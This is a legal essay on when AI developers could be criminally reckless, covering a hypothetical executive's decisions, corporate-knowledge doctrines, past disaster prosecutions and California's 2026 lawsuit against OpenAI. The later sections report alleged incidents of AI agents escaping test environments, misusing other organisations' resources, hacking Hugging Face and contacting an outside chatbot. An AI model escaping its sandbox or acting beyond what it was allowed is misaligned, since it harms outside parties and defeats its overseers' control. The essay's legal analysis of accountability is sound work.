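Criminal law requires the guilty act and the guilty mind to coincide. If Ines honestly believed in June that the model was safe, nothing she learned in August can make the June release reckless.

Prosecutors can, however, focus on a decision made before the moment of harm. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a man with epilepsy had a seizure while driving in Buffalo, and his car killed four girls. He was unconscious when it hit them, so his movements at that moment were not acts. New York's highest court still allowed the prosecution, because he had chosen to drive knowing that he was prone to seizures.

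Some critics think courts reach such results by arbitrarily choosing how far back to look. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whose work Katz (2022) discusses in *Proximate Cause in Moore's Act and Crime*, replies that courts have no such choice because they look at every moment. If the act and the mental state coincided at any moment, and the harm followed from that act in the right way, the defendant is liable unless she has a defence. So prosecutors could examine Ines's whole year, but they would have to find a single decision that was reckless when she made it.

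A person can be culpable for an earlier decision even if a later one was justified. *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (Alexander 2021) gives the example of Alice, who blows up a dam to flood Ben's farm. The water will now destroy a town unless she diverts it onto the farm, so she does. She is right to divert it, but she is still guilty because blowing up the dam was a culpable act. Similarly, suppose thieves copied Ines's model, and she then released it so that hospitals could find their own weaknesses before the thieves did. The release might be justified, but her earlier decision to leave the model badly guarded might still be reckless.

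### Building the capabilities

To be reckless in January, Ines would have to be aware that training the model, or merely possessing it, endangered people. Usually neither would. A company can build a model that is good at hacking, use it to repair its own software, and never give anyone else access to it.

In *When Are Inchoate Crimes Culpable and Why?* (2009), a chapter of their book, Alexander and Ferzan argue that any dangerous project becomes culpable only when a person unleashes a risk that she believes she can no longer control "through exercise of reason and will alone". Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2012), in *The Locus of Culpability*, call an unjustified act of this kind the "sole locus of culpability". Until she unleashes the risk, she can still change her mind, and they don't think anyone deserves punishment for something she might yet decide not to do.

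This part of the theory protects Ines in January, but it also protects people who are harder to sympathise with. Simons says that a terrorist who has smuggled a bomb onto an aircraft would have committed no crime if he was sure it could not go off until he pressed the switch. He calls this part of the theory "precariously proximate to the precipice of the preposterous". He also accepts that it is less lenient than it sounds, because a man who carries a loaded gun usually realises that he might drop it, and so has already unleashed a small risk. Likewise, an executive who knows that thieves might steal her model has unleashed a small risk by building it, and she needs a reason for taking that risk.

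Culpability depends on what the person believes about her control. Alexander and Ferzan say that even Superman acts culpably if he fires a gun, because kryptonite might stop him from catching the bullet. Simons points out that, on their own theory, Superman is culpable only if the possibility of kryptonite occurs to him. On that theory, an executive who has never doubted her company's security would likewise not be culpable for the risk that it fails.

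Existing attempt law can apply before anyone gives up control. Under the Model Penal Code, a "substantial step" towards a crime may be enough. But attempt generally requires an intention to cause the harm, which Ines lacks. The relevant offence for her is reckless endangerment, and prosecutors would need evidence that she knew her project was already putting people in danger of death or serious injury. Such evidence would be rare at this stage.

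### Running risky tests

The March tests are different because a model can cause harm while its developer is testing it. Ines would have to be aware that the model might escape the simulated network and injure people outside. Reckless endangerment could then apply directly, because no customer's decision would come between her conduct and the danger.

An executive who knew of the Hugging Face incident could not assume that isolation would contain a model. On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, she would unleash a risk when she started a test from which she believed the model might escape, even if she had a switch to stop it, because the model might do damage before anyone noticed.

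But a risk of stolen data would not be enough for that offence. Tests also have a strong justification, because if nobody runs dangerous ones, the model's customers may be the first to discover what it can do. A fair jury would ask whether Ines could have learned the same thing more safely, for instance by running fewer copies at once.

### Choosing component tests only

Approving the April plan hurts nobody in itself. It becomes dangerous only if Ines later releases the model without knowing about a lethal combination of capabilities that the plan failed to reveal. Her approval can be the reckless act only if she foresaw that sequence in April.

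Alexander and Ferzan discuss a similar problem. A driver notices on his way home that his brakes are soft. He knows it would be reckless to drive the next day without having them fixed, and that he will probably forget by morning, so he decides to write himself a note but never does. They say he may be reckless that evening, even if he remembers the brakes the next morning, because he consciously ran the risk that he would forget, drive and cause an accident. He was not reckless if he never wrote the note because he came home to find his father dying.

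Simons thinks Alexander and Ferzan's theory cannot explain the difference. Suppose the driver forgets to write the note because his partner in crime calls about a bank robbery. This is a terrible reason for forgetting, but once the call distracts him he is no longer thinking about the brakes, so Alexander and Ferzan must excuse him too. They can blame him only if he thought about the note and decided not to write it.

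Ines decided on her plan, but she is like the culpable driver only if she also realised that she would probably forget the plan's limits, or would release the model regardless of them. If she expected to reconsider before the release, she still had control. The April plan is therefore a weak basis for a prosecution, unless she arranged for good component scores to trigger a release automatically.

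On a rival view, the fault for an earlier choice carries forward to a later act. The best-known example is drunkenness. Yaffe, in *Intoxication, Recklessness and Negligence*, imagines three airline passengers who each take someone else's suitcase. One realises that it may not be his, one is in a hurry and doesn't check, and one is too drunk to notice. The Model Penal Code treats the drunk passenger as reckless if he would have been aware of the risk when sober. This rule does not apply if he got drunk through no fault of his own, for example because a flight attendant had been putting vodka in his soda water.

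In *What's Wrong with Involuntary Manslaughter?*, Garvey describes a broader version, which he calls the prior-choice theory. It permits punishing a person who kills without noticing the risk only if her failure to notice resulted from an earlier culpable choice.

Alexander and Ferzan also look at earlier choices, but they judge each one separately. They imagine three men who get equally drunk in a pub. Joe can't find his car and passes out in the car park, John drives home dangerously without hitting anyone, and Jake kills the occupants of another car. If drinking without giving up their keys was unjustifiably risky, all three are equally culpable for doing it, and what happened next makes no difference unless John or Jake realised that his driving was dangerous. Simons agrees that luck should not matter, but objects that John and Jake made a decision that Joe never faced. They still had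 some control over whether to drive and could fairly be expected to use it.

A court could not simply treat Ines like a drunk driver, because the Code's special rule covers intoxication, not poor test plans. The cases are similar in that by June she may sincerely believe the model is safe, and her ignorance is partly her own doing. But the rule is hard to defend even for intoxication. Yaffe worries that it counts the same fault twice. The law may first compare the drunk passenger with a sober person, which makes him negligent, and then treat his negligence as recklessness, both times because he chose to drink.

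Yaffe's own defence of the rule depends on what earlier conduct reveals. If a driver regularly rolls through stop signs when pedestrians are nearby, the habit may not be culpable in itself, but it suggests that he cares less about other people than most drivers do. When he later overlooks a danger, we can be more confident that he did so because he doesn't care. Yaffe thinks voluntary drunkenness can support a similar inference, but only if certain claims about alcohol and attention turn out to be true. A jury might draw the same inference about Ines from her April plan. The plan would show something about her priorities, but not that she was aware of the danger in June, which the ordinary definition of recklessness requires.

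### Declining an end-to-end test

In May, an engineer offers to find out whether the model can carry out a whole attack, and Ines says no. This looks like wilful blindness. Simons (2022) explains in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* that American courts use the doctrine mainly for crimes that require knowledge. For example, a courier who suspects that a sealed box contains drugs and deliberately avoids looking inside can be convicted as if he knew.

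In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court's leading decision on the subject, a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. He failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers to an American company.

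The Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Knowing of a risk and being indifferent to it is not enough. Pentalpha was liable even under this stricter test. The Court could think of no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later.

*Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Court took its test for willful blindness from criminal law. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *The New Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (2012), Justice Kennedy observed in dissent that the decision appeared to endorse the doctrine for every federal crime involving knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) likewise described the decision as potentially setting the standard for all those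 crimes.

If Ines had no specific suspicion in May, she was not wilfully blind. She may have known that component tests often miss things, but that is different from believing that her own model very probably had a lethal combination of abilities. Even a specific suspicion might not be strong enough. If she thought there was a 20% chance that the model could shut down a hospital, she was aware of a serious risk but not of a high probability.

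The Model Penal Code's version of the doctrine, in the text at UMKC School of Law, treats a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". This is less demanding in that he need not have avoided finding out, but the exception for actual belief makes it harder to satisfy. An executive like Colin, who sincerely inferred from the component tests that the whole model was safe, would fall within that exception.

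It is also unclear whether turning down a test is a "deliberate action" in the sense that *Global-Tech* requires. Every developer leaves thousands of tests undone. Ines's refusal is more suspicious than never thinking of the test, but cancelling it halfway through because the results were starting to look bad would be much stronger evidence. So would hiring outside testers and giving them a version without the tools her customers would get, which would be very close to what Pentalpha did to its lawyer.

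Her reasons matter as well. Simons says that a person who suspects a fact is not wilfully blind if she had an innocent reason for not checking, such as a justified fear for her own safety. In an example he cites from the philosopher Alexander Sarch, a drug company declines to investigate a danger to a small number of patients because the delay would deprive many others of an immediate benefit. Even if that decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, so the company is less culpable than one that sells the drug knowing it will harm those patients. Ines could make a similar argument if hospitals urgently needed her model to repair flaws that criminals were already exploiting, but not if she was trying to launch before a trade fair. Fear that test results would be used against her in civil court would be no better an excuse, although Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*,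 expects liability to discourage developers from investigating risks.

Avoiding a check looks worse the easier the check is. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender, whose definition Simons quotes, would apply the doctrine to people who fail to use "reliable, quick, and ordinary measures" to learn the truth. Perrier (2025) suggests in *Operationalising Extended Cognition* that a company's decision not to run a fast, inexpensive query of its own data could become evidence of wilful blindness. An end-to-end test takes time and isn't perfectly reliable, but if Ines's engineers had already built the simulated network for the March tests, running the model on it again would be fairly ordinary.

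Homicide cases pose a further obstacle, because courts have applied wilful blindness to existing facts and not to results. In *State v. Nations*, reprinted by Open Casebook, a Missouri court explains that the Model Penal Code drew the same line. What a model can do is an existing fact, so an executive could in principle be wilfully blind to it, but whether patients will die is a result. Simons notes that extreme indifference plays a similar role for results, and gives the example of an arsonist who turns off a video feed from inside a house because she doesn't want to know whether the person in it is likely to die.

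In a manslaughter case, though, wilful blindness is of little use to prosecutors against developers who don't look for risks. If Ines suspected that the risk was substantial, she already had the awareness that recklessness requires, and prosecutors need not prove that she avoided finding out more. If she had no suspicion, the doctrine doesn't help them either.

Ines's refusal is still relevant to whether the release was justified. Suppose she thought in May that there was a 10% chance of a lethal combination, and a 20% chance that releasing a model with one would kill somebody. The risk from an untested release was 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%. If an end-to-end test would find such a combination 80% of the time, and she would cancel the release if it did, testing would reduce the risk to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4%. By refusing a two-week delay, she accepted an additional 1.6% chance of a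 death. These numbers are invented, but anyone who believed something like them would find the refusal very hard to justify. The reckless act would be the June release, and the May refusal would help to prove that the release was reckless.

### Releasing the model

On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, publishing the weights is a clear case of giving up control, because Ines can't recall the copies. If she believes there is a 2% chance that somebody will die, she has unleashed that whole risk at once by publishing, and her culpability depends on whether her reasons were good enough in June.

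If she keeps the weights on her own computers and sells access, she keeps some control. Suppose she believes her staff would notice and stop three out of four lethal attacks in time. A risk of 0.5% is then beyond her control as soon as she opens the service, and the other 1.5% depends on what she and her staff do afterwards. She still needs a justification for the 0.5%. If she knew an attack might be over before anyone switched the model off, she can't defend herself by saying she could have switched it off at any time.

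The theory has an awkward consequence. Suppose a second executive sells access to the same model and is completely confident that she can stop every attack. Alexander and Ferzan would not punish her, however foolish her confidence, because she believes she is unleashing no risk. They treat a driver who speeds round a blind bend the same way if he is sure he can stop in time. In practice, a jury might well not believe that the executive was so confident.

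The distinction between the two kinds of release is still useful. A person about to do something irrevocable should use her last chance to think. An executive who is unsure about a combination can reasonably start with restricted access, watch what happens, and keep the option of stopping. If she publishes the weights instead, she gives up that option knowing she may need it.

### Keeping the model available after warnings

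By August, Ines may know far more than she did in June. Two customers might have reported, for example, that the model chained several minor flaws together and took over a hospital's test network. If she believes them and leaves the service running, she is aware of the danger at the time of her conduct, and she no longer has to infer it from component scores.

Her defence lawyer might object that she did nothing in August. Criminal law does not usually punish people for failing to act, but it makes an exception for people who created the danger. *§ 9.07 Omissions*, from a criminal-law textbook, explains that a person who wrongfully puts somebody in jeopardy has a duty to help, and can sometimes be liable for failing to do so even when not liable for the original act. English law extends the duty to people who create a danger by accident. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep holding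 a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he failed to deal with the fire once he knew about it.

Prosecutors may not need this exception for a hosted model. Ines's company answers requests every day, on its own computers and for money. It would be natural to describe this as continuing to supply the model, which is an act rather than a failure to act, just as it is when a shop keeps selling contaminated food after a warning.

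If the weights are open, Ines can do much less in August. Nobody can withdraw the model, so she cannot be guilty of failing to do so. She could still warn hospitals, publish what she knows about the attack and help people repair the flaws, and if the duty applies to her, it would presumably require some of this. But prosecutors would mostly have to rely on what she knew when she published the weights. An executive with less control after release has fewer later decisions to answer for, which is one more reason to judge the original decision strictly.

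The strongest case against Ines is probably that she kept hosting the model after a specific warning, because that is when she knows most about the risk and can still act. A warning does not automatically make continued hosting reckless, since the warning may be vague or wrong, and sudden withdrawal could harm hospitals that depend on the service. But if the warning is credible, she can often restrict the dangerous uses while her staff investigate.

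### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners show what can happen when a manufacturer assesses a system in pieces. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty reading from one sensor led an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation experts, reported in October 2019 that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. The US National Transportation Safety Board had found the month before that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement MCAS would cause, but not the sensor failure that could trigger it. In the accidents, that failure also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude,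 so the crews had to deal with several problems at once.

The criminal case was instead about deceiving a regulator. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed to defer the prosecution if the company paid more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration group that decides what training pilots need. In 2016 the two pilots discovered that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, and they concealed it. As a result, the manuals and training materials for American airlines left MCAS out.

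In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots, of fraud. In 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In November 2025 the same judge granted the government's request to dismiss the case.

No American court tried the question of whether piecemeal assessment can be reckless, so the case doesn't show that it can't be. Both crashes happened abroad, which would have made an ordinary American homicide prosecution difficult. But the case does suggest why prosecutors may prefer to charge fraud. Prosecutors could point to a particular fact, the date employees learned it, and the regulator those employees hid it from. To show that the safety assessment was reckless, prosecutors would have had to prove that somebody saw the danger in what it left out.

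An AI developer could face the same kind of charge. If Ines's May test had revealed a lethal combination and she had then sent a regulator only the reassuring component scores, her deception might be much easier to prove than recklessness about the hospital. If she had avoided the test and told the regulator that the model could not carry out a whole attack, prosecutors might use wilful blindness to argue that she knew this was false. They would still need to show that she believed it was very probably false. Fraud also generally requires an intention to deceive.

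### The L'Aquila earthquake trial

The L'Aquila case concerned people who assess a danger rather than those who create it. In early 2009 a series of small earthquakes alarmed residents of L'Aquila, in central Italy. A government commission of experts met there on 31 March to discuss the risk. Its members thought a major earthquake was unlikely but could not be ruled out. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger, because the small shocks were releasing energy. He also agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

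Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter. They argued that the group had assessed the risk superficially, and that its reassurances had persuaded some residents to stay indoors on a night they would otherwise have spent outside. The prosecutors did not claim that anybody could have predicted the earthquake. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. Two years later an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in November 2015.

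The charge was negligent manslaughter, which does not require awareness of the risk, so even the original convictions did not establish recklessness. The experts also did not cause the earthquake, whereas a developer creates the danger that its staff assess. The case is more useful for judging what testers and executives say about a risk. The experts had left open the possibility of a major earthquake, and only the conviction of the official who told the public there was no danger survived.

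If Ines's engineers had written that the component tests could not rule out a successful attack on a hospital, and she had announced that the model was safe, she would be in a worse legal position than they would. Her announcement could be a separate culpable act if it led hospitals to drop precautions. To prove that she was reckless rather than negligent in making it, prosecutors would have to show that she had read the engineers' warning and understood that people might die if hospitals relied on her announcement.

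## Whose awareness counts in a company, and how it could be proved

Ines made every decision herself, so prosecutors had only one person's state of mind to examine. In a large AI company, dozens of people contribute to a release, and perhaps none of them knows all the facts that make it dangerous.

Suppose Joan runs a team that tests a model's hacking ability. She finds that it can take over a hospital's network if somebody first gives it an employee's password, but this doesn't alarm her because hospitals guard their passwords. Omar runs a separate team that tests persuasion. He finds that the model can talk two in five clerks into giving away their passwords, but he assumes an amateur could do little with one. Frances, the executive in charge of releases, receives a one-page summary that lists both results as acceptable, and she approves the model. A user combines the two abilities, and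 several patients die.

Joan and Omar each relied on an obstacle that the other had seen the model overcome. Nobody foresaw the attack, although the company's files contained all the information needed to foresee it. Whether the company itself was reckless depends on the legal test for what a company is aware of.

### Adding up what employees know

In American federal courts, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The leading case for this rule, known as *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates that its traffic managers had paid on sugar shipments. The employee can be quite junior, and the company may be liable even if it had forbidden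 what he did.

Homicide is mostly a matter for the states, though, and the Model Penal Code makes it harder for prosecutors to convict a company. For a crime such as manslaughter, it generally makes a company liable only if the board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. Frances would probably qualify, but Joan and Omar might not.

Both rules require at least one guilty person, and this company doesn't have one. Prosecutors might therefore turn to the collective-knowledge doctrine, which comes mainly from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, but it hadn't reported those of a customer who repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing over several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jurors to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees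 knew between them, so that if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The appeals court approved, reasoning that corporations "compartmentalize knowledge" and that it didn't matter whether employees in one department knew what those in another were doing.

On that approach, Joan and Omar's company knew about the hacking and about the passwords. Saying that it was aware of the danger goes further, because nobody had drawn that conclusion. Two people who each hold half of a treasure map have the whole map between them, but it would be odd to say that they know where the treasure is. Even in *Bank of New England*, the jurors could not find that the bank had acted wilfully just by adding up what its employees knew. They had to find either that an employee had acted wilfully or that the bank as an institution had been flagrantly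 indifferent.

Other courts disagree about how far the doctrine goes. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. set aside a verdict because the trial judge had let jurors pool what different employees knew. The statute in that case treats reckless disregard of the truth as a form of knowledge. But when federal prosecutors charged Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, over a gas explosion that killed eight people in 2010, the trial judge accepted a version of collective knowledge for companies with a legal duty to prevent the violation. A jury convicted PG&E in 2016 of breaking pipeline-safety rules and obstructing the investigation.

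Recklessness means going ahead despite a danger one has noticed, and nobody at this company noticed the danger. Supporters of the doctrine can fairly say that a company should not benefit from keeping its teams apart, but a court that called this company reckless would be punishing bad organisation as if it were a more serious fault.

Prosecutors would do better to ask who knew that the teams were working separately. Suppose Frances designed the process, knew that no one would ever compare Joan's findings with Omar's, and thought the gap could well hide something lethal. She would be in the same position as Una, who believed her company's model was dangerous but could not say how. Frances's own recklessness would be enough to convict the company under either American rule, and prosecutors would not need to combine what different employees knew. If the gap never occurred to her, she was negligent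 at most, however obvious it seems afterwards.

### Senior managers in English law

Under the identification doctrine, English courts have traditionally attributed to a company only the state of mind of the people who form its "directing mind and will", usually its directors and anyone to whom they have fully handed over their powers. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket branch charged a customer more than the advertised price for washing powder because the branch manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager's fault was not Tesco's. The doctrine benefits large companies because their directors are far removed from day-to-day operations.

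It also defeated the best-known attempt to convict a company by adding up the faults of individuals. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Prosecutors charged the operator, P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter. The judge stopped the case against the company in 1990 because the evidence did not show that any one senior person was guilty, and he refused to let prosecutors combine the failings of several people.

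Parliament has since widened the group of people whose guilt counts as the company's. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty if a senior manager commits an economic crime while acting within the actual or apparent scope of her authority. Senior managers include anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run a substantial part of the business. Legislation that the government introduced in February 2025 as the Crime and Policing Bill extends the rule to every criminal offence.

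The wider rule would cover Frances, and might cover Joan and Omar if their teams were large enough. It would not help prosecutors in this case, because one senior manager still has to commit the whole offence, and the company isn't guilty if each manager committed only part of it. For deaths, England has a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how the company managed its activities and does not require anybody to have been aware of the risk.

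### Charging the officers

Prosecutors can charge individuals as well as companies, and only individuals can go to prison. But to convict an individual of a crime of recklessness, they must prove that she was aware of the risk herself. A manager is not guilty merely because her subordinate knew of the risk.

American law relaxes this requirement in a few fields. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The chain's president said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court still upheld his misdemeanour conviction, for which he was fined $250, because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had failed to do so.

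In the divided-knowledge case, Frances had the authority to make the two teams talk to each other, but prosecutors cannot use *Park*'s responsible corporate officer doctrine to treat that authority as awareness. The doctrine grew out of food and drug statutes that require no guilty mind, and manslaughter requires one. A legislature could create a similar duty for people who approve AI releases.

### Ford and PG&E

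Two American prosecutions of companies over deaths illustrate these difficulties. *State v. Ford Motor Co.*, the Pinto case, arose from the deaths of three teenagers whose car caught fire in August 1978 after a van hit it from behind. A grand jury indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide, but no executive faced charges. The company faced a maximum fine of $30,000.

The judge would not let prosecutors try Ford simply for designing the car badly years before, because Indiana had only recently changed its law. They had to show that the company had recklessly failed to repair the car or warn its owners during the 41 days before the crash. Ford had announced a recall that June. It argued that it was contacting owners as fast as it could, and that the van had been going so fast that other small cars would have burned too. The judge excluded many of the internal documents that prosecutors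 hoped would prove what Ford knew, largely because they concerned earlier models. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

An AI developer could benefit from similar rulings. Prosecutors might have strong evidence that its engineers worried about an earlier model, but a judge might decide that this proves little about the model that caused the harm.

PG&E's second case ended differently. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a transmission tower about a century old, a power line came loose, and the resulting Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. It paid about $3.5 million in fines, plus $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation. The district attorney charged no individuals.

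In California, involuntary manslaughter of this kind requires only criminal negligence, while unlawfully causing a fire requires recklessness, which the statute defines much as the Model Penal Code does. PG&E therefore admitted to recklessness about the fire but only to negligence about the deaths. Because it pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whose awareness made the company reckless. The plea shows that a large company can be convicted of a crime of recklessness, but it gives little guidance on how to prove recklessness against a company that contests the charge.

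### What documents can prove

Executives rarely admit that they noticed a danger, so prosecutors usually have to infer their awareness from documents. AI developers produce many such documents and publish some of them.

A system card undermines the defence that the company's knowledge was divided, because somebody has to collect every team's results to write one. If Joan's finding is on page 40 and Omar's is on page 90, at least one person probably read both. That person had the information needed to see the danger, though she may have been reading only for typos. The card is much weaker evidence of what Frances knew, unless she read it through before approving it. American courts generally allow prosecutors to use a company's own statements against it, despite the usual rule against hearsay. The company would find it harder to use the card as proof that its safeguards worked, and would probably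 have to call the people who tested them to testify.

An internal warning is more specific. Suppose Joan's deputy hears about Omar's results and emails Frances to say that the model could obtain a password and then shut down a hospital. The email proves that the deputy was aware of the danger, but he is not reckless, because he reported it and did not release anything. If Frances released the model without opening the email, prosecutors again have to combine one employee's awareness with another's act.

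Her reply would therefore be valuable evidence. If she wrote that the safeguards would stop the model from asking for passwords, she had noticed the danger and thought she had dealt with it, so a jury would have to decide whether she sincerely believed the remaining risk was small. If she asked the deputy to stop putting such things in writing, it would be difficult to believe that she hadn't noticed the danger.

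Public statements about risk are harder to interpret because they can help either side. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. That statement would help a prosecutor to prove awareness, but it would also help the defence to prove care, since a careless developer would not have looked for such capabilities or would have kept quiet about them.

What the company believed depends partly on what it meant by "critical". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Somebody who said that a critical capability could not be ruled out might therefore have been thinking of deaths, or only of economic damage. A cautious company might also say this well before it thought the capability probable.

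The safeguards that follow such a statement matter more than its wording. If a developer says it can't rule out a dangerous capability, then restricts access, tests the restrictions and delays the launch until they work, the statement helps explain why it took those precautions, and the developer looks like the employer in *People v. Reagan*. A developer that launches without adequate safeguards after making the same statement has given prosecutors a dated record of its awareness. Judges and juries should consider these statements together with what the company did next, because if they treated the admission alone as proof of guilt, lawyers would soon advise developers never to make one.

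### Whether jurors can tell the states of mind apart

Even with good documents, a jury has to sort the defendant's state of mind into one of the law's categories. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Francis Shen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can do this. They wrote short stories about a man who causes harm, each in five versions, in which he acts purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without fault. American adults read the stories online. In one experiment, they rated how much punishment the man deserved from 0 to 9. In another, they used definitions based on the Model Penal Code to classify his state of mind.

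The participants were fairly good at recognising purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but bad at telling knowing conduct from reckless conduct. Even with the definitions in front of them, they correctly classified only about half of the knowing stories and fewer than half of the reckless ones. Random guessing would have got a fifth right. They also tended to give John much the same punishment in both kinds of story.

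Confusing knowledge with recklessness matters most where a murder conviction depends on knowledge and a manslaughter conviction on recklessness. It would matter less in a manslaughter case against an AI executive, because proof of knowledge also satisfies a requirement of recklessness. A juror who thought that Frances knew people would die, when she only knew they might, would still decide that element correctly. Confusing recklessness with negligence is more dangerous, since it can decide whether she is guilty of manslaughter at all. If jurors often fail to recognise recklessness, some of them will mistake it for negligence.

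The participants' task in the experiments was also easier than a juror's in a real trial. The stories told them what John was thinking, so they only had to choose a label for it. Jurors in Frances's case would have to work out what she was thinking from emails and minutes, after learning that patients had died.

That last fact could distort their judgement. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. When they described the decision as one the city still had to make, 24% were in favour. They gave others the same information but added that a flood had since happened, and 57% of that group thought the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

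The study was about negligence, but the bias would probably do more harm to a defendant accused of recklessness. If a danger looks obvious after a disaster, jurors can easily conclude that an intelligent executive must have seen it. In the divided-knowledge case, the prosecutor would show Joan's and Omar's findings side by side, and jurors would quickly see the connection. Defence lawyers would have to persuade them that nobody at the company had seen the two findings together.

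### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first large court case over the Hugging Face incident is civil. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses them of endangering the public by "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading people about how safely they developed those models.

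He claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. To support the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This resembles how the test for recklessness weighs risks against the reasons for taking them, but a civil court can do it without deciding what any executive was thinking.

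Nobody could go to prison as a result of Bonta's lawsuit. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. The larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested it.

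Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, he also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

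A later incident may be worse for OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped from its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

OpenAI rejects the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained to CBS News that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading AI companies had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state also accuses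 OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The company denies this and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

OpenAI's point about other laboratories is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it could hurt the company on the question of awareness. If every major developer had identified the problem before July, it is harder for any of them to say they were unaware of it. If they identified it only afterwards, the point helps OpenAI.

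Other plaintiffs make similar allegations in civil cases. A non-profit law group claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control before the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. In a suit about harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, disregarded repeated warnings from experts.

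### What a criminal prosecutor would have to add

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) sums up the state's allegations as deception and recklessness. Bonta could win on either of his claims without proving criminal recklessness or showing that any particular person consciously disregarded a risk to life.

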